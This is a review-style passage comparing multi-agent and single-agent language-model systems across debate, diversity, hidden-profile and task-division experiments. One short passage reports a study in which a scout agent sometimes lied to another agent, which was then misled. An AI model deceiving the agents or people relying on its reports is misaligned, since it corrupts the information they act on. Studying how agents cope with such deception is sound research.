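Confusing variety with ability can also make variety look more useful than it is. If a developer replaces one of three copies of a model with a stronger model from another company and the score rises, either the added variety or the stronger model could explain the gain. Separating the two effects requires comparing varied and uniform teams whose members are equally capable.

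### Mixed teams in debate

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among different models with debates among copies of each one. It used three small models for text and another three for questions with images. The debates followed Du and colleagues' protocol, Liang and colleagues' version with opposing roles, or a third format in which each agent reasons by a different method.

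| Format and type of question | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Opposing roles, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Different methods, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary debate, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Opposing roles, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Different methods, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

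In six comparisons, the mixed team beat the best single-model team once, tied with it once and scored between the best and worst single-model teams four times. The one win is doubtful because, in the paper's main results, a team of Qwen models averaged 49.5% on the same three image tests, which would make that comparison a tie.

Mixed teams nevertheless scored much closer to the best single-model team than to the worst. One of the image models was very weak, yet a mixed team that included it in an ordinary debate scored less than a point below the best single-model team. In these tests, mixing was a reasonable safeguard for someone who didn't know which model was best. The comparison leaves out a vote on the mixed teams' first answers, which might have given the same protection with less computation. A mixed debate can't be relied on to limit the harm from a weak member, though, because *Talk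 Isn't Always Cheap* found losses even in teams of mostly stronger models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand, though not specifically debates between different models. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, the right answer came up during the discussion, but the final step did not select it.

### Choosing models by how they produce answers

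A team might do better if its designer chose models for their differences instead of taking models with different names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to do this without questions from the target task. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how much the two models in each pair differed in the way they produced text.

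The measure uses file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts built in similar ways take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress together to 1,600 bytes, the distance between them is 0.6. If they compress together to only 1,050 bytes, because the second adds almost nothing to the first, the distance is 0.05.

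Length and the mix of characters also affect this distance, so a model that often uses bullet points would look different from one that doesn't. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, which keeps its length and characters but destroys their order. They then calculated how much further apart the original responses were than expected from the shuffled ones. This excess distance reflects how each model orders and structures its text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, and acknowledge that it doesn't reveal the computation inside a model.

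Pairs that differed more by this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and was weaker with simpler compressors.

They then scored all 501,942 possible teams of five for diversity and kept the top 200. For each, they found comparison teams with similar average accuracy and a similar spread between strong and weak members. They matched the teams on one half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half, repeated this with 20 different splits, and used a regression to adjust for any remaining difference in ability. A team answered a question only if at least three of its five members agreed.

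The diverse teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable teams. They gave 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. Wrong answers fell on all ten benchmarks, and right answers rose on nine. The final adjustment for ability reduced the gain in right answers from 1.95 to 0.84 per 100 questions, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from small differences in ability that remained after matching.

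Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which most of the models did badly, was the exception. On it, the diverse teams gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, leaving 5.5 more unanswered. When few members know the answer, variety prevents wrong majorities but can also prevent right ones. When four members had to agree, the diverse teams similarly answered less often across the benchmarks, and they were no more accurate when they did answer.

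This is good evidence that variety between models has some benefit in itself, although Tieman and Markou haven't yet repeated the test on new models or benchmarks. The benefit is small compared with the differences between models. The table shows the number of correct answers per 100 questions.

| | Diverse teams | Equally capable teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Vote, at least three of five agreeing | 72.4 | 71.6 |
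| Vote, most common answer | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member | 84.7 | 84.4 |

The most-common-answer vote is the fairer comparison with a single model, because it leaves only ties unanswered. It beat the average member by 12.6 points, but the best member, chosen using the other half of the questions, beat the vote by 6.6 points. Tieman and Markou chose the teams for variety alone, so many combined strong models with much weaker ones. Kim recommends measuring ability first and looking for complementary errors only among models of similar strength. A fairer test of mixing would choose teams that way and compare each team with the same number of samples from its best member.

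## Agents that hold different information or do different parts of a task

In nearly all the teams described so far, every agent could read everything relevant to the question. In other teams, one agent knows a fact the others don't, or does a part of the job the others never see. These teams can't rely on a vote, because a vote combines the agents' conclusions and leaves out the facts behind them.

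### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with the *hidden-profile* test. Suppose four interviewers have to choose between two candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same two points in Ben's favour. Ana has four, but each interviewer knows only one, and each knows a different one. Each interviewer counts two points for Ben and one for Ana, so all four vote for Ben. If they pooled their facts, Ana would win by four points to two. Adding interviewers with the same facts wouldn't help, and neither would a better way of counting the votes.

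Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, had four agents decide whether to evacuate a village to a city across a bridge, a town beyond a tunnel, or a hill. Every agent read that a mudslide had blocked the driveway to the hill. One agent also knew that the river was just below the bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The other two held facts that together showed there was a fire in the tunnel. The right choice was to walk up the hill, but the agents had to combine their facts to work that out. They talked for 15 rounds, and their prompts didn't mention that they held different facts.

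The table gives the share of GPT-4.1 agents that chose correctly, averaged over this scenario and two similar ones.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has some of the facts | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| Each agent has all the facts | 43.3% | 68.9% |

Discussion helped agents with split facts, but they still did much worse than a single agent working alone with all the facts. Discussion gained even more points for agents that already had all the facts, so some of its benefit must come from something other than exchanging information. Groups of people had the same difficulty. They were right 15.6% of the time after discussing split facts, compared with 41.7% for individuals with all the facts.

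The share of agents choosing the correct destination rose from 17.8% under a very cooperative prompt to 33.9% under a very hostile one, which is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing randomly among three destinations. Li, Naito and Shirado take the rise as a sign that confrontation counteracts the bias towards shared facts. But under the most hostile prompt, the correct destination never won a majority of the group, which suggests that the agents spread out over the options because the prompt told them to oppose one another.

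Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives clearer evidence, because a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time on its tasks. Groups of four chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 episodes for each model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36%. Those other groups did worse than chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

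The models could judge the evidence once they had it, so the groups must have failed while exchanging or weighing it. Anthropic compares this with research on people, who often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the group agrees. Conformity causes similar failures in debates. Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter might help, but it would also make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As it lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

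Agents need to exchange facts when no single agent can hold them all, perhaps because the facts don't fit in one context window or because their owners won't share them. Otherwise, splitting the facts among agents only loses information, and even the best groups lost about 15 points. Personas don't give agents different information. For example, the five roles in Microsoft's diagnostic panel all worked from the same findings about the patient.

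### Large teams working on software

Agents can also come to hold different information by exploring different parts of a large task. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings counted. Anthropic compared this team with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview.

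| | Cooperating team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The team seems three times as efficient, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to search. Anthropic judges that the two methods cost about the same per flaw when only flaws in the core code are counted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cooperation made the search cheaper. Much of the difference may come from the team's freedom to choose where to look.

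Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. The benefit of combining them would be lopsided, though, because the independent agents found 21 flaws in total and would have added only nine to the team's results.

The 45 agents started with the same prompt but came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools. Prescribed roles made little difference in another trial, in which teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Under one prompt, agents had to form teams; a second specified teams such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing; and a third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The games were bad in every version, so the trial may have been unable to detect a modest benefit from roles.

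Agents that run on the same model and start in similar circumstances often make the same choice. In an early version of the game trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate copies of the code. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects: a program that draws images by tracing rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a third experiment, agents that had to share a limited system sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and it accepted 117. Giving each agent a different part of the work could prevent such duplication even if it didn't make any agent more accurate.

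### One agent for each person

Sometimes each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of people who share something limited, such as a budget or a calendar. It compared a team of agents, one for each person, with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served everyone. The tests covered five models and 77 scenarios in four environments, and the coordinator did better in all four environments.

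In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers had to get their code approved before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and a booking counted only if the patient it displaced got another appointment. The table shows the share of the best achievable result that teams reached with each of two Claude models when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

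| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams didn't do worse for lack of computation. In the three environments that the researchers are releasing as a benchmark, running every scenario once with an Opus 5 team took about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used for all the arrangements.

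Information got lost in several ways. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed to the order. In the clinic, information often arrived but had no effect. When patients' details came in over several calls, the Opus 5 agent dealing with a missed patient already had all the relevant facts in 57% of cases. When agents shared the computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

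More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about each patient. Fixes aimed at a specific failure worked better. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the failures, compared with 46% for a rerun without the block.

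Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the coordinator ran without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that the team would beat a coordinator that had them. A coordinator may also be impossible in practice if people don't want to share their private information with a common agent. They may then have to accept somewhat worse results from separate agents.

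### Why splitting a task can lose information

A developer can also split one user's task among several agents by choice. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for caution. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M a message that another agent writes from C, and Y the correct answer. The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, gives

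I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal agent that has C could write the message M itself and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so it can never do worse than the recipient.

Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, however, and may do better with a short, well-organised message. The inequality also assumes that the team starts with the same information as the single agent, so it doesn't apply when agents use their separate budgets to look up different things.

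Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. In one team, agents worked through a plan in sequence. In another, a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver each worked on the full question, and a final agent merged their outputs. The table gives average accuracy over two sets of questions.

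| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Steps in sequence | Four roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With the larger token limit, the teams that used roles or debate scored nearly as well as the single agent, but the sequential team still scored about four points lower. The single agent also tended to use fewer tokens than allowed. Teams beat the single agent with a limit of 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. The sequential team also beat it when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, which supports the idea that splitting a task helps when one agent can't make good use of what it reads.

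### Which tasks gain from division

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The four kinds of team ranged from independent agents to groups with a central planner. For each task, the table compares the average score of one agent with that of the best-scoring kind of team.

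| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis gained the most. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at effects on operations. Minecraft planning got worse because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, but only a third agent's work was necessary. The smaller gains in the table are doubtful because picking the best of four teams after seeing the results favours the teams.

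Even the financial result doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. When the agents never communicated and software joined their outputs together, they scored 57% higher than a single agent, compared with 81% higher for the team with a central planner. So about 70% of the gain came without any coordination. The researchers matched the maximum number of steps but report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so the comparison wasn't strictly equal. The extra computation may explain part of the gain in finance, but it can't explain the losses in planning.

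Kim, Gu and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Their multi-agent system used one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. The three shared a limit on generated tokens, which the researchers based on the single agent's use.

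The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. In the two where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the changes it was ordered to make exactly as written. Yang and Shi knew of this flaw and didn't rerun the full experiment with a fix. The size of the loss may reflect this team more than teams in general, although the experiment also illustrates how dividing a job can keep information from the agent that needs it.

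*PACE* (2026), which pools comparisons that control for computation, lists four situations in which teams came out ahead:

- the researchers had not fully equalised the computation
- a tight limit cut the single agent's reasoning short
- experts had designed the workflow and included outside checks
- the task split into parts that agents could do in parallel

Only the last two are clear reasons to build a team.

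Long tasks may be another reason to divide work among agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a single agent that makes more mistakes as its record of earlier work grows, and a team in which each handover adds errors. Suppose a fresh agent gets 2% of steps wrong, and a single agent's error rate climbs from there towards 6% over a long task. If handing each step to a fresh agent adds three percentage points, the team's error rate is 5%, and the single agent's eventually exceeds it. If each handover adds five points, the team's rate is 7%, so the single agent does better however long the task.

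The point at which splitting a task becomes worthwhile depends on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, splitting the work into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better with one agent working through the task in order. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments, a single agent that could load instructions as needed frequently produced better work than a main agent with specialised helpers, though it gives no matched figures. Anthropic still recommends helpers when one agent's context has become too full, when tasks can run in parallel, or when the instructions for different jobs conflict.

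### Commercial products that run several agents

AI companies already sell modes that run several agents at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes two kinds. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same task, which is close to repeated sampling. Claude Research has a lead agent that gives different parts of a question to other agents, and Claude Code can divide up a programming job in the same way. More recent products use agents that work for different people. Paliskara and colleagues mention OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. That setup is much like the one that did badly in their tests.

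No vendor seems to have published a comparison of its multi-agent mode with the same model working alone on an equal budget. Anthropic reported that Claude Research scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test, but Epoch AI notes that it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI counts the ability to spend more tokens as an advantage, because one agent might not be able to use that many in a single context. That is plausible for a long research question, but separate single-agent runs, merged at the end, could use the extra tokens too. Kim, Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, came closest to a vendor's equal-budget comparison, but they tested experimental teams and not a commercial product.

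Epoch AI also expects hand-written roles to disappear. Claude Research's prompts specified which agent should search, which should handle citations and how many agents to start. Epoch AI argues that companies will instead train models to decide when to start other agents, how to divide the work and what to share, much as training made it unnecessary to tell models to think step by step.

Anthropic's game-building trial gives this argument some support. The results depended heavily on the model and little on the assigned roles. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often produced conflicting code and abandoned it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Sonnet 5 specifically to work with other agents, so the improvement may have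 come from better general ability.
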